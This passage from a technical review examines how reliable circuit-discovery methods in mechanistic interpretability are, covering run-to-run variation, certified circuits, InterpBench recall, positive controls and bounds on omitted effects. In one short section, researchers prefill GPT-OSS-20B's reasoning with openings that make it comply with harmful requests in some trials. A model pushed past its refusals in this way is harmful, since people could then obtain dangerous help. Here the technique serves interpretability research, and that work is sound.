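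Méloux and colleagues note that they tested only EAP and its variants, on three simple tasks, and measured exact effects in only one model. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so the strong edges could be stable even if the weak ones change. The researchers add that unstable results don't prove that several circuits are equally correct, since more data or better estimates might remove some of the instability.

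None of these indices can serve as σ, because they aren't in units of effect and they depend on how many edges score close to the cut-off. Tiny errors will change which edges the circuit includes if hundreds score that close, while even fairly large errors will leave it unchanged if none do.

### How much retrained models vary

All the measurements so far concern one fixed model. Researchers also compare a model before and after further training and attribute the differences to the training method. A second run of the same method might produce somewhat different changes, so the noise in these comparisons includes the variation between runs.

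*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this variation for benchmark scores. It repeated a fine-tuning recipe with new random seeds, which changed the initial values of the added weights and the order of the data. Scores varied across training runs about twice as much as expected from the usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of test questions.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* did the same for a model's internal activity. It recorded which learned features in two layers of Qwen3-1.7B were active together on 500 samples of general text and kept the 10,000 strongest links. It measured the distance between two models as 1 minus the Jaccard index of their links. The study compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement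 learning.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the original model | Runs farther from the original than any two reruns are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Someone who looked at a single DPO or GRPO run might have attributed its whole distance from the original model to the method. For SFT, the distance from the original model was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. However, four reruns can't give a *p*-value below 1/5, because if the original model were just another run, any of the five models could have been the outlier. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns, whatever the size of the effect. In a later set of 20 SFT runs, every run's distance from the original model fell outside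 the range of distances between reruns, which gives a *p*-value of 1/21.

The GRPO result is a non-detection, and the method may still have made a consistent change. If each run changed different links at random, two runs would be twice as far from each other as from the original model. For GRPO, these two distances were about equal, which could mean that all its runs share a change. But the distances would also be about equal, without any shared change, if training randomly switched the same borderline links on and off. The distances alone are therefore not enough to tell which explanation is right.

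Hardware also added noise. Rebuilding a model's links on the same type of GPU gave identical results, but on another type the links shifted by about as much as they differ between two reruns. Rounding is usually suspected, because it hardly affects any single number but can push borderline links across a cut-off. In an earlier analysis that mixed GPU types, the number of DPO runs outside the range rose from 0 to 2 to 4 out of four as training lengthened from 12 to 29 to 60 steps. On a single type of GPU, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and the authors withdrew their claim of a trend.

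These distances describe links between features that are active together, not causal effects, so they can't serve as σ for patching. They do show that a claim about a training method needs another source of variation in its standard error. If an edge's average effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ<sub>run</sub>, and researchers measure *k* runs with *n* fresh prompts each, the standard error is

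$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{kn}}$$

For example, suppose σ is 0.2 logits and σ<sub>run</sub> is 0.03. With one run and 100 prompts, including the variation between runs raises the detection limit for a single test from 0.066 to 0.119. Using 10,000 prompts lowers it only to 0.099, whereas four runs with 100 prompts each lower it to 0.059. The variation between runs can be left out when the claim is about one particular model.

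### Keeping only the stable edges

One response to unstable circuits is to keep only the edges that appear every time. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does this for circuits that change with the pruning threshold. It prunes one graph of the influences between learned features with several combinations of thresholds and records how often each edge survives. Edges that always survive form the core. Parekh calls other edges contingent if they survive at least half the time and noise if they don't.

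The method never measures the graph a second time, so "noise" is a misleading name here. An edge's survival rate mostly reflects the size of its influence relative to the thresholds. Across 25 threshold combinations in Gemma-2-2B, edges that always survived had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only once. If each threshold is stricter than the last, the core is the same as the strictest circuit. Parekh avoids this by pairing strict thresholds on features with loose thresholds on edges, and vice versa.

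The core left out a substantial part of the effect. Parekh copied the activity of its features from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift over 20 prompts was 19.4, compared with 34.2 for all the features in any of the pruned circuits. The core produced 57% of that larger shift, while the same number of random features produced 20%. In another analysis, contingent edges carried 45% of the total influence. That figure is hard to interpret because the paper also reports 78% for the core, and both can't be shares of the same total. An edge's survival was only weakly correlated with the effect of removing it (a rank correlation of 0.29), and Parekh notes that the method doesn't control the false discovery rate.

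Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a formal guarantee against changes in the data. Their procedure deletes each example with probability *p*<sub>del</sub>, runs any circuit-finding method on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. If a component appears in more than a fraction τ of the circuits, with allowance for sampling error, the procedure certifies it as in. If it is absent from more than τ of them, the procedure certifies it as out. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the component out of the circuit. With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions would stay the same after anyone added, removed or replaced up to *r* examples, where

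$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they used τ = 0.9 and *p*<sub>del</sub> = 0.95, which gives *r* = 9. The certified circuit contained 12.9% of the edges and always predicted the right name. Ordinary EAP-IG needed 30% of the edges to reach the same accuracy. On Greater-Than, certification reduced the share of edges from 4% to 1%.

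Deleting more examples strengthens the guarantee but leaves less data for each run. With 100 prompts, each run had an average of five prompts on the indirect-object task and one on Greater-Than, where *r* was 50. An edge whose effect is clear only after averaging over many prompts is unlikely to appear consistently.

The table shows what would happen to four hypothetical edges if each run averaged exact effects over five prompts and kept edges above 0.05 logits. For simplicity, it uses a fixed threshold rather than top-*k* selection.

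| Average effect | Spread between prompts | Runs that include the edge | Decision at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | over 99.9% | in |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 65% | abstain |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | practically none | out |
| 0 | 0.01 | practically none | out |

The first three edges all have real effects, but only one enters the circuit. With all 100 prompts, the effect of 0.02 would be 20 standard errors from zero. The procedure still treats that edge like the one with no effect, because it certifies that the decision to exclude an edge is stable, not that the edge's effect is zero.

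Anani and colleagues see the exclusions as an advantage, since unstable components often respond to incidental features of the data. In an image classifier's circuit for digital watches, the components the procedure abstained on tended to respond to hands and wrists. On ordinary test images, certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits and 78% for the full classifier. On deliberately difficult images, the certified circuits reached 94% and the full classifier 7%. Some components outside the circuits must therefore have affected the classifier's answers, often for the worse. Leaving them out may give a cleaner account of what a watch looks like, but it may also omit part of the reason the classifier makes mistakes.

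The certified circuits were also highly repeatable, with an average overlap of 0.973 over 40 repetitions for each of 100 image classes. But only the random deletions changed between repetitions, while the images stayed the same. Like 40 readings of one prepared sample, these repetitions miss the variation between samples.

Researchers can use survival rates without discarding the weaker edges. If they also published each edge's average effect and standard error, readers could distinguish the edge with a stable effect of 0.02 from the edge with no effect.

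## Tests on signals known to be there

Blanks contain no real effects, so they can only measure how often a method reports an effect that doesn't exist. To measure how often it misses a real one, researchers need a case where they already know the answer, like a sample that a chemist has spiked. They can build a network around a circuit of their own choosing, score a method against an answer that the field has agreed on, or add a positive control to an ordinary study. The usual measure of success is recall, the share of the true components that a method finds.

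### Networks built around a chosen circuit

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2 small. Every weight comes from the program, so researchers know the true circuit exactly. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that these compiled transformers look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share neurons.

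Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small networks to implement circuits chosen in advance. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr programs, and the last is a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The training builds on an earlier method that pairs some of the network's nodes (its heads and MLPs) with the nodes of the intended circuit. It copies activity from one input into another at the same node in both, and penalises the network if its output then differs from the circuit's. Because the earlier method never intervenes on nodes outside the circuit, they can end up doing part of the work. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for every node *V* outside the circuit:

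$$\sum_{b,\,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\;M(b\mid V\leftarrow V(s))\big)$$

Here *b* is an input with correct answer *y*<sub>b</sub>, and *s* is the input that supplies the replacement activity. The penalty is large if replacing the activity of *V* makes the answer wrong. They trained the 16 main networks until, on validation data, replacements inside the circuit always had the intended result and replacements outside it never changed the answer.

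When Gupta and colleagues set activity to zero instead of copying it from another input, nodes outside the known circuits did affect the output. They note that this may mean the circuits are not entirely correct, although researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable.

### How many known edges the methods find

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted missed and false edges on the 16 main networks, whose circuits have two to eight edges each. They compared edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG with their own method, CircuitLasso, which fits a sparse regression to recorded activity and needs no interventions.

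| Method | Average recall | Missed edges per network | False edges per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.30 | 2.23 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.49 | 1.65 | 0.54 |
| CircuitLasso (linear) | 0.40 | 1.90 | 0.44 |

Even EAP-IG missed about half of the edges, and misses made up 72–81% of each method's errors. Sampling noise doesn't seem to be the main reason, because on 11 of the 16 networks each method made the same number of errors in all three trials. In all nine networks with two true edges, EAP-IG found exactly one. This may be due to the cut-off or the way of counting edges rather than to effects too small to measure. Yin and colleagues consider false edges generally more of a problem in practice than missed ones, but for a safety check, missed edges are the bigger problem.

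Recall also depends on how many edges a method keeps. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this by scoring the whole ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives about 0.5. *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, uses InterpBench for the one part of its circuit track with a known circuit. The methods' InterpBench scores in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) range from 0.71 to 0.81, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking. Even at 0.81, a true edge in a network with 1,000 false edges would rank below 190 of them on average.

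The rest of *MIB*'s circuit track uses ordinary models and scores circuits by faithfulness, which can rank the methods differently. A version of EAP that replaces activity with its average scored 0.78 on the known circuits, while the standard EAP-IG scored 0.71. But on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the EAP circuits differed from perfect faithfulness by an average of 0.29 and the EAP-IG circuits by only 0.03. None of the five newer entries in the shared task had a score on the known circuits, so their improvements in faithfulness are little evidence of whether they miss fewer components.

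In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits scores higher on faithfulness. They made candidates of equal size by swapping some components of known or previously published circuits for others. They counted a candidate as better if it more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts. On ten InterpBench networks, the worse candidate scored higher on faithfulness in 0.7–16.3% of pairs when they replaced all activity outside the circuit with activity from other prompts.

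Replacing activity with zeros could give much worse results. In one network, choosing by faithfulness then gave the wrong circuit in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and a candidate. On average, the wrongly chosen circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the rejected ones. The test of which circuit was better also relied on replacing activity, so it doesn't show the mechanism directly either.

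The same study found that copying only the edges InterpBench lists can leave out real contributions, so Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each node in the circuit. The resulting circuits had 72–587 edges. Yin and colleagues used different networks, but if those have the same problem, some of the "false" edges in the table above may be real.

For natural models, the closest thing to a known answer is a circuit that people worked out by hand. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, compares several methods with the published heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The EAP family found 60–67% of them. Its circuits still scored perfectly on a patching test of the behaviour, so that test did not detect the missing heads. Another method, CD-T, selected mostly MLPs and found none of the published heads. The original analysts also relied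 on patching and chose which effects were large enough to include, so they may have missed weak heads too. This measure of recall doesn't fall if a new method misses the same ones.

### Why built circuits may be easier to find

In the InterpBench networks, replacing a node inside the circuit usually changes the answer, and replacing one outside it almost never does, because training penalises every outside node that affects the answer. Without this training, a natural network may have effects of every size from large to negligible. Chemists check a detection limit by testing samples spiked with an amount close to that limit. InterpBench has few effects that are small but not negligible, so we can't use its recall figures to work out the smallest effect a method can detect.

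The training also rules out much of the self-repair seen in GPT-2 small. If a backup head could take over from a circuit node, replacing that node would not have the result the training requires. Each network performs only one task, while the components of a language model take part in many.

In one respect, though, these networks may be harder to analyze than natural ones. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because they were trained to perfect accuracy. This could handicap EAP, which estimates effects from gradients. ACDC, which intervenes on each edge instead, did significantly better than EAP in their tests, but not significantly better than EAP with integrated gradients. ACDC's results also suggest that the trained circuits are harder to find than the Tracr originals. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on networks this simple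 will not give faithful results in the largest models. Success on these networks is much weaker evidence that a method will work in the largest models.

### Positive controls inside a study

A positive control tests the method in the same study, and often on the same model, as the null result it is meant to support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight language models could tell when someone had altered their internal activity. Over 11,216 paired trials, their reports separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, practically chance. To check that the procedure could detect a model with this ability, Ferrara ran it on a model fine-tuned to report such changes. That model correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, although the alterations used directions absent from its training.

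The control shows that the procedure detects a model that is always right, which is the strongest possible signal, but not whether it would detect a model that is right 52% of the time. Ferrara uses a separate statistical test for weak signals, which puts any advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. The study concerns what models report about themselves, not which components matter, but a search for components also needs both a test on a known signal and an upper limit on any effect it did not detect.

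### A position where the control failed

In the refusal study, Reblitz-Richardson used a positive control that did not work. One question was whether the direction in a model's activity that separates refusing from complying lies within a "moral subspace", spanned by three directions associated with moral content. The measure was the fraction of the direction's length that falls inside the subspace, from 0 to 1. It captures geometry rather than causal effect, but like any other measure it needs a critical level and a positive control.

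Reblitz-Richardson tested OLMo-3-7B-Instruct at the marker just before the model's reply, where the decision to refuse shows up. The blank was a set of random directions that varied in the same way as the model's activity, and the 95th percentile of their scores was 0.557. The positive controls were moral directions, each held out in turn, which should lie largely within the moral subspace. They scored only 0.40–0.47, below that threshold. The test could not detect even a moral direction at that position, so a low score for a refusal direction would not have shown that it was unrelated to morality.

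This happened because activity at this position varies in few independent ways. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio, which applies the formula for the effective number of components to the variances of the activity along its principal directions, and got 14.7. In a space with 14.7 equal dimensions, a random direction has on average 3/14.7 of its squared length inside any three of them, which gives a typical score of √(3/14.7) = 0.45, about what the moral directions scored. Where the model was processing the text of the request, the ratio was between 40 and 63, so the same calculation gives only 0.22–0.27, and the moral control behaved normally there.

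A low ratio doesn't always invalidate the test, so researchers have to run the positive control to find out whether it does. In GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio at the corresponding position was even lower, at 9.4, but the positive control scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48.

### The calibration ladder and the stated limits

To prevent this kind of mistake, Reblitz-Richardson recommends placing every measurement on a calibration ladder. From bottom to top, the rungs should be the floor (the score when nothing is there), the matched null, the measurement, and the range of the positive controls. A low measurement is informative only if the positive controls score above the null. It is then evidence against an effect as strong as the controls, but weaker effects could still go undetected because the ladder has only one rung with a known signal.

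Reblitz-Richardson also wants researchers to state, with every null result, what the test could have detected, but one of the examples doesn't quite do this. In OLMo, the study reports no link between the refusal and judgement directions "detectable above" a cosine of 0.10, against a null of 0.41. (The cosine measures how closely two directions align, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, ignoring sign.) The 0.10 appears to be the measured value, and 0.41 is what Currie calls the critical level, so the detection limit must be above 0.41.

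The study gives limits for 23 pairs of requests (0.0238 for refusal and 0.0086 for moral judgement) without error rates, which makes the limits harder to use. If the refusal limit assumes 5% false alarms and 5% misses, as chemists do, the critical level, above which a measured change counts as a detection, is half the limit, or 0.012. If it assumes a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the critical level is 0.017. A measured change of 0.015 would count as a detection under the first assumption but not the second.

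The first analysis used the limit itself as the threshold for measured effects, which is the mistake chemists made with three sigma. It also compared two effects by whether each exceeded the limit, an error described earlier. The limit depends on the number of pairs. If the spread stays the same, a limit of 0.0238 with 23 pairs corresponds to about 0.034 with 11. Effects of 0.030 and 0.038 would both exceed the limit with 23 pairs, but only the larger would exceed it with 11, even though the model hadn't changed.

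Reblitz-Richardson now compares ratios of effects and puts a confidence interval on the difference between them. With 23 pairs, swapping only the moral directions produced 34% of the full swap's effect on refusal and 52% of its effect on moral judgement. The two scores have different limits, but the effects can be compared as shares of a full swap's effect. One such comparison remained unresolved after a replication raised the total to 42 pairs, as expected from an earlier power calculation.

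### Saturated outcomes and late layers

A real effect can also go undetected because the outcome is already at its upper or lower limit. This happened with refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and again in GPT-OSS-20B. Reblitz-Richardson wrote the beginning of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning for it. The model refused all seven times when the opening treated a harmless request as harmful, but never complied in seven attempts when the opening excused a harmful request. It looked as if reasoning could push this model only towards refusal, and the confidence interval for the asymmetry had a width of zero.

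But the model normally refused all of those harmful requests, so they were the hardest cases to shift. The zero-width interval also came from resampling seven identical failures. The true success rate could have been as high as 43% by the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of trials. When Reblitz-Richardson tried a graded series of openings, the strongest made the model comply in six of ten cases, and in five of ten when repeated.

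The measured effect also depends on the layer. In Llama, swapping in activity from a request without the harmful content lowered the refusal score by 0.11–0.20 at layers 8, 12 and 14, but by only 0.014 at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model's answer was already determined by then. Someone who tested only layer 16 might have concluded that the harmful content had no effect on refusal.

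All of this comes from one research programme on four models, and each problem appeared in only one or two of them. The study also describes only the failures that someone caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many went unnoticed.

### When the planted signal is itself wrong

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how sensitivity varied across four combinations of model and layer. The study trained sparse autoencoders on two small Pythia models and labelled each feature with the next word it was most associated with. It then removed the feature's contribution and checked whether predictions of that word suffered more than other predictions:

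$$S_f=\frac{\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

Here Δ*L*<sub>C</sub> is the increase in prediction error where the labelled word comes next, Δ*L*<sub>¬C</sub> is the increase elsewhere, and SE is the standard error of the difference. The test supported a label if *S*<sub>f</sub> exceeded 1.96 and the error for the labelled word rose. It supported the labels of 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% for controls matched for how often and how strongly they were active.

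The other 55% of features may have been mislabeled, or the test may have missed their effects. To find out, the study removed a direction that ought to matter for each word, the gradient of the word's score, which is the direction in which a small change in activity raises the score fastest.

| Model and layer | Known directions detected | Known directions with the wrong effect | Features supported |
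|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% | 42% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% | 58% |

A direction had the wrong effect if removing it harmed predictions of its word less than other predictions. The study used the control only in settings where this happened less than 10% of the time, which excluded both settings in the larger model. This exclusion makes sense because a control for known signals has to contain those signals. At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, the test supported 42% of ordinary features but detected only 7% of the known directions, so the problem was probably with the directions. A possible reason is that a gradient describes only the effects of small changes, and removing a direction completely can be a large change.

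In the two remaining settings, the test detected 90% of the known directions. This rate is probably too high, because the study used the same score to decide which settings were valid and to count detections. That tended to exclude settings with low detection rates. Across all four settings, the rate was about 61%. The known directions should also have unusually strong effects, so the 90% rate is little evidence of how well the test detects weak features.

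A second test activated each feature where it was normally inactive. It supported 100 of the 222 features that the removal test had not supported, so at least some of the apparent absences of an effect depended on the choice of intervention.

The study also includes a simulated physics experiment in which a chosen cut-off hides an easily measured signal. The method infers an unseen particle when part of a conserved quantity is missing, but it excludes any imbalance below 6% of the incoming amount. It therefore missed particles carrying 2.5% and 5% of that amount, although they created imbalances of 16 and 31 standard errors. A positive control with a much larger imbalance would have passed without revealing this limit.

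### Planting effects of graded size and spread

A recovery curve would show how the chance of detection falls as an effect becomes weaker or more widely spread. InterpBench, *MIB* and these positive controls do not provide one, because none of them varies strength and spread together. The following experiment could measure the curve.

1. Choose a total effect, such as 0.5 or 2 logits, and a number of edges to share it. Repeat for many combinations of the two.
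2. Add a small contribution to each chosen edge that appears on the clean prompts but not on the corrupted ones, since patching detects only what differs between them.
3. Patch the edges separately and together on a large number of prompts, to confirm that the planted effects are real and have the intended size.
4. Mix the altered models with unaltered copies and run the complete search on all of them, including its usual pruning threshold, without telling the analysts which is which.
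5. Record the share of planted edges that the search finds, the share of the total effect they carry, and the number of false alarms in the unaltered copies.

The search in the earlier example covered 30,000 edges using 100 prompts, with a spread of 0.2 logits and a critical level of 0.093. If the planted effects simply add and the search has no further cut-off, the expected recall is as follows.

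| Edges sharing the effect | Recall, 2 logits in total | Recall, 0.5 logits in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | practically 100% | 64% |
| 10 | practically 100% | 2% |
| 20 | 64% | practically 0 |
| 30 | 9% | practically 0 |
| 40 | 2% | practically 0 |

A method that finds every edge when ten edges share a total effect of 2 logits would miss nearly all of them when 40 edges share the same total. A test with one strong planted signal would not reveal this steep drop in detection.

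Repeating the experiment with more prompts would help explain the misses. If sampling noise is responsible, the search will find weaker edges. If a pruning threshold is responsible, recall will stay near zero for effects below that threshold. If other components compensate, patching the planted edges one at a time will show a smaller effect than patching them together, however many prompts the researchers use.

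The planted effects also need to resemble natural ones. Contributions added by hand might be unusually regular and therefore too easy to find. Training could produce more realistic ones, perhaps with a version of the InterpBench penalty that pushes each component toward a small effect instead of none. But training may not spread the effect as intended, which makes the check in step 3 more important. The test would also need several models, because a hundred edges planted in one model and tested on the same prompts are not a hundred independent trials.

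## Bounds on what a circuit leaves out

Researchers don't know the right answer in advance for an ordinary model, but they can still measure how much of its behaviour or activity the circuit or learned features do not account for. If this remainder is small, the search cannot have missed much, at least for the prompts and output measure used.

### Why attribution misses components

Kramár and colleagues published AtP* in 2024, along with a diagnostic that puts an upper bound on the effect of any component AtP* misses. AtP* ranks components by their attribution scores, and researchers then patch the top ones exactly. This corrects scores that were too high, but it can't correct scores so low that the components were never patched. Kramár and colleagues traced such misses to saturated attention and effects that cancel, both described earlier.

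The estimate can be far too small when attention is saturated. Suppose one word gets 99.9% of a head's attention and the corrupted activity would cut that to 5%. A linear estimate from the clean activity predicts a drop of about 1 percentage point instead of 95. AtP* recomputes the attention exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

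As an example of cancellation, suppose a component's direct effect is 1.0 and its indirect effect, through later layers, is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If an estimate makes the indirect effect 10% too large, it becomes −0.99 and the estimated total falls to 0.01. AtP* repeats the estimate once for every layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. In a twelve-layer model where the whole indirect effect passes through one layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The sum is divided by 11 rather than 12 to correct for the component's own layer, so the average is 1.1/11, or 0.1, which equals the true effect by coincidence.

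In Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, two of the three worst misses that this step corrected had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The step helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because effects that nearly cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another.

### An upper bound on any single miss

Neither correction guarantees that AtP* finds everything. The diagnostic therefore tests the components that AtP* did not select.

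1. Set aside the top-ranked components, for example the top 1,024.
2. Draw a random subset of the rest, giving each component a small chance *p* of inclusion, such as 1%. Patch the whole subset at once on a random prompt pair and record the effect. Repeat many times.
3. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it. The difference estimates the component's own effect.
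4. Choose a size θ and test the null hypothesis that the component's true effect is at least θ. This reverses the usual test, in which the null hypothesis is that there is no effect.
5. Find the smallest θ at which the test rejects the null hypothesis for every component. That θ is the upper bound on any single miss.

The test statistic for one component is

$$t=\frac{\theta-|\bar i_+-\bar i_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/n_+ + s_-^2/n_-}}$$

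where *ī*<sub>+</sub>, *s*<sub>+</sub> and *n*<sub>+</sub> are the average effect, standard deviation and number of the subsets that contain the component, and the symbols with a minus sign describe the subsets that don't. There is no need to correct for the number of components, because the bound holds only if every one of them passes.

For example, suppose that 10,000 components remain, *p* is 1%, and the effects of the subsets have a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. After 320,000 runs, each component has been in about 3,200 subsets, and its estimated effect has a standard error of 0.0018 logits. Even if every component's average effect is zero, the largest of the 10,000 estimates will be about four standard errors from zero by chance. The 95% bound is 1.645 standard errors above that, or about 0.01 logits.

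On a single prompt pair in Pythia-12B, the bound settled fairly early at the largest effect among the components AtP* had missed. Across a set of prompt pairs, AtP* missed no component with a large effect, and the bound kept falling with more runs. For this set, the diagnostic also took much less compute than patching the 1,024 selected components on every pair.

The bound assumes that effects roughly add up. If they interact, the estimate for a component is off by *p* times the sum of its interactions with the others, so small subsets keep this error small. But small subsets also miss redundancy. In the earlier example, a later component responds fully as long as it receives 60 of 100 signals. A 1% subset will usually remove about one of them, so the diagnostic would show no effect, although patching all 100 removes 2 logits.

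Averaging over prompts can also hide a component. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded only to one particular name. A component that changes the output by 0.5 logits on one prompt pair in 120 has an average effect of 0.004 logits, well under a bound of 0.01.

### From one component to the total

Bounding the effect of each component only weakly bounds their combined effect. If 10,000 components each have an effect below 0.01 logits, their sum could be as high as 100. A total that large is unlikely, but an average effect of 0.00036 would be enough to produce GPT-2 small's entire logit difference of 3.56 on the indirect-object task. To limit the sum to 0.1 by bounding components one at a time, we would need to bound each effect at 0.00001, a thousandth of the bound in the example, which would take a million times as many runs.

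Patching all the unselected components at once takes far less compute than patching them separately, and doing so on fresh prompts gives a confidence interval for their joint effect. If the output falls by 0.05 logits with a standard error of 0.02, the joint effect is below 0.083 logits at 95% confidence. Faithfulness scores already rely on this intervention, but papers usually report them as ratios without an interval.

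The joint effect equals the sum only if effects add, and effects of opposite sign still cancel. Five thousand components that raise the logit difference by 0.01 and five thousand that lower it by 0.01 have a joint effect of zero. The diagnostic's random subsets can help here, because few of them balance exactly. If *e*<sub>i</sub> is the effect of component *i*, *N* the number of components and *s* the standard deviation of the subsets' effects, then, when effects add,

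$$\sum_i e_i^2\le\frac{s^2}{p(1-p)},\qquad \sum_i|e_i|\le\sqrt{N\sum_i e_i^2}$$

With *s* = 0.1, the second limit is again about 100 logits, so the worst case is still possible in this example. With *s* = 0.001, the limit would be about 1 logit. A researcher who runs the diagnostic already has the data for this calculation.

### How much of the score the kept edges hold

A cheaper kind of accounting uses the attribution scores themselves. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, scored edges with a variant of EAP-IG that they call CEAP. Whereas EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in the edge's activity, CEAP multiplies the slope at each step by the change in activity at that step:

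$$I(a)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big)$$

Here *a* is one number in the edge's activity, *M* is the output measure and *x*<sup>k</sup> is the *k*-th point on the path. In the limit of many small steps, if a set of edges intercepts every route to the output, the scores in the set add up to the whole change in the output.

For each prompt, Wu and colleagues then calculated the share of the total score that the circuit keeps:

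$$R=\frac{\sum_{e\in\text{circuit}}|s_e|}{\sum_{e\in\text{all edges}}|s_e|}$$

They compared *R* with unfaithfulness, which is how far a circuit's faithfulness is from the perfect value of 1. Circuits that kept a larger share of the score tended to be more faithful. The relationship held up well across prompt templates on three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and at all the circuit sizes they tried.

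The share was lowest on prompts where the model only weakly preferred the right answer. On these prompts the top edges contribute much less than usual, while the many weak edges contribute nearly as much. For example, the kept edges might have a total score of 4.5 on one prompt and 0.9 on another, while the rest fall only from 0.5 to 0.3. The share then drops from 90% to 75%, even though the omitted score is smaller on the second prompt.

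Dividing the gap between circuit and model by a weak preference can make a circuit look extremely unfaithful. On one sentence, unfaithfulness rose from 0.27 with 31 edges to around 80 with a larger circuit. Wu and colleagues found that the undivided gap tended to be smaller on prompts with a weak preference, so they consider the extreme values largely harmless. That seems right for comparing prompts, but both ratios are hard to use as bounds. The gap in logits or probability is easier to interpret.

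A circuit's share of the total score can differ from the share of the behaviour it reproduces, because the total counts each edge along a route separately. Suppose a behaviour depends on a chain of three edges, each with a score of 1. A circuit that keeps two of them holds 67% of the score but produces none of the behaviour, because the missing edge breaks the chain. The total also uses absolute values, so it counts opposing edges in full even if their effects cancel.

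Any of these figures may change with the wording of the prompts. Wu and colleagues found that the templates for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. A circuit could therefore leave a small remainder on one group while omitting nearly everything the model uses for the other.

### Error nodes and pruning in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs show part of what they leave unexplained. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to explain a model's next word on a single prompt. They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and graph how its features influence one another and the output. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLPs exactly, so the graph also contains error nodes, which supply the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction.

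With the error nodes, the graph's model gives exactly the same output as the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the prompt in question, because the errors would be different on another prompt. Error nodes influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't trace what caused them, and nobody can interpret them.

To measure each node's influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute strengths of the links and scale them so that the links into any node add up to 1. If *A* is the resulting table of direct links, the influence along routes of every length is

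$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. Two scores then describe how much of the graph consists of features rather than errors. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be followed all the way back to the words of the prompt.

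The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because errors enter at every step. If error nodes supply 20% of every node's input, then 80% of the influence is traceable one step back, 64% two steps back and 51% three steps back. In one example with 10 million features, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the completeness score was almost as high, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37 because these graphs have longer paths, which give errors more chances to enter.

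Even before pruning, a substantial part of the influence is unexplained. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links, so graphs are pruned, which leaves out more. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the links responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically keeps one node in ten and one link in 500. The table shows the effect of different settings on one prompt, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

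| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

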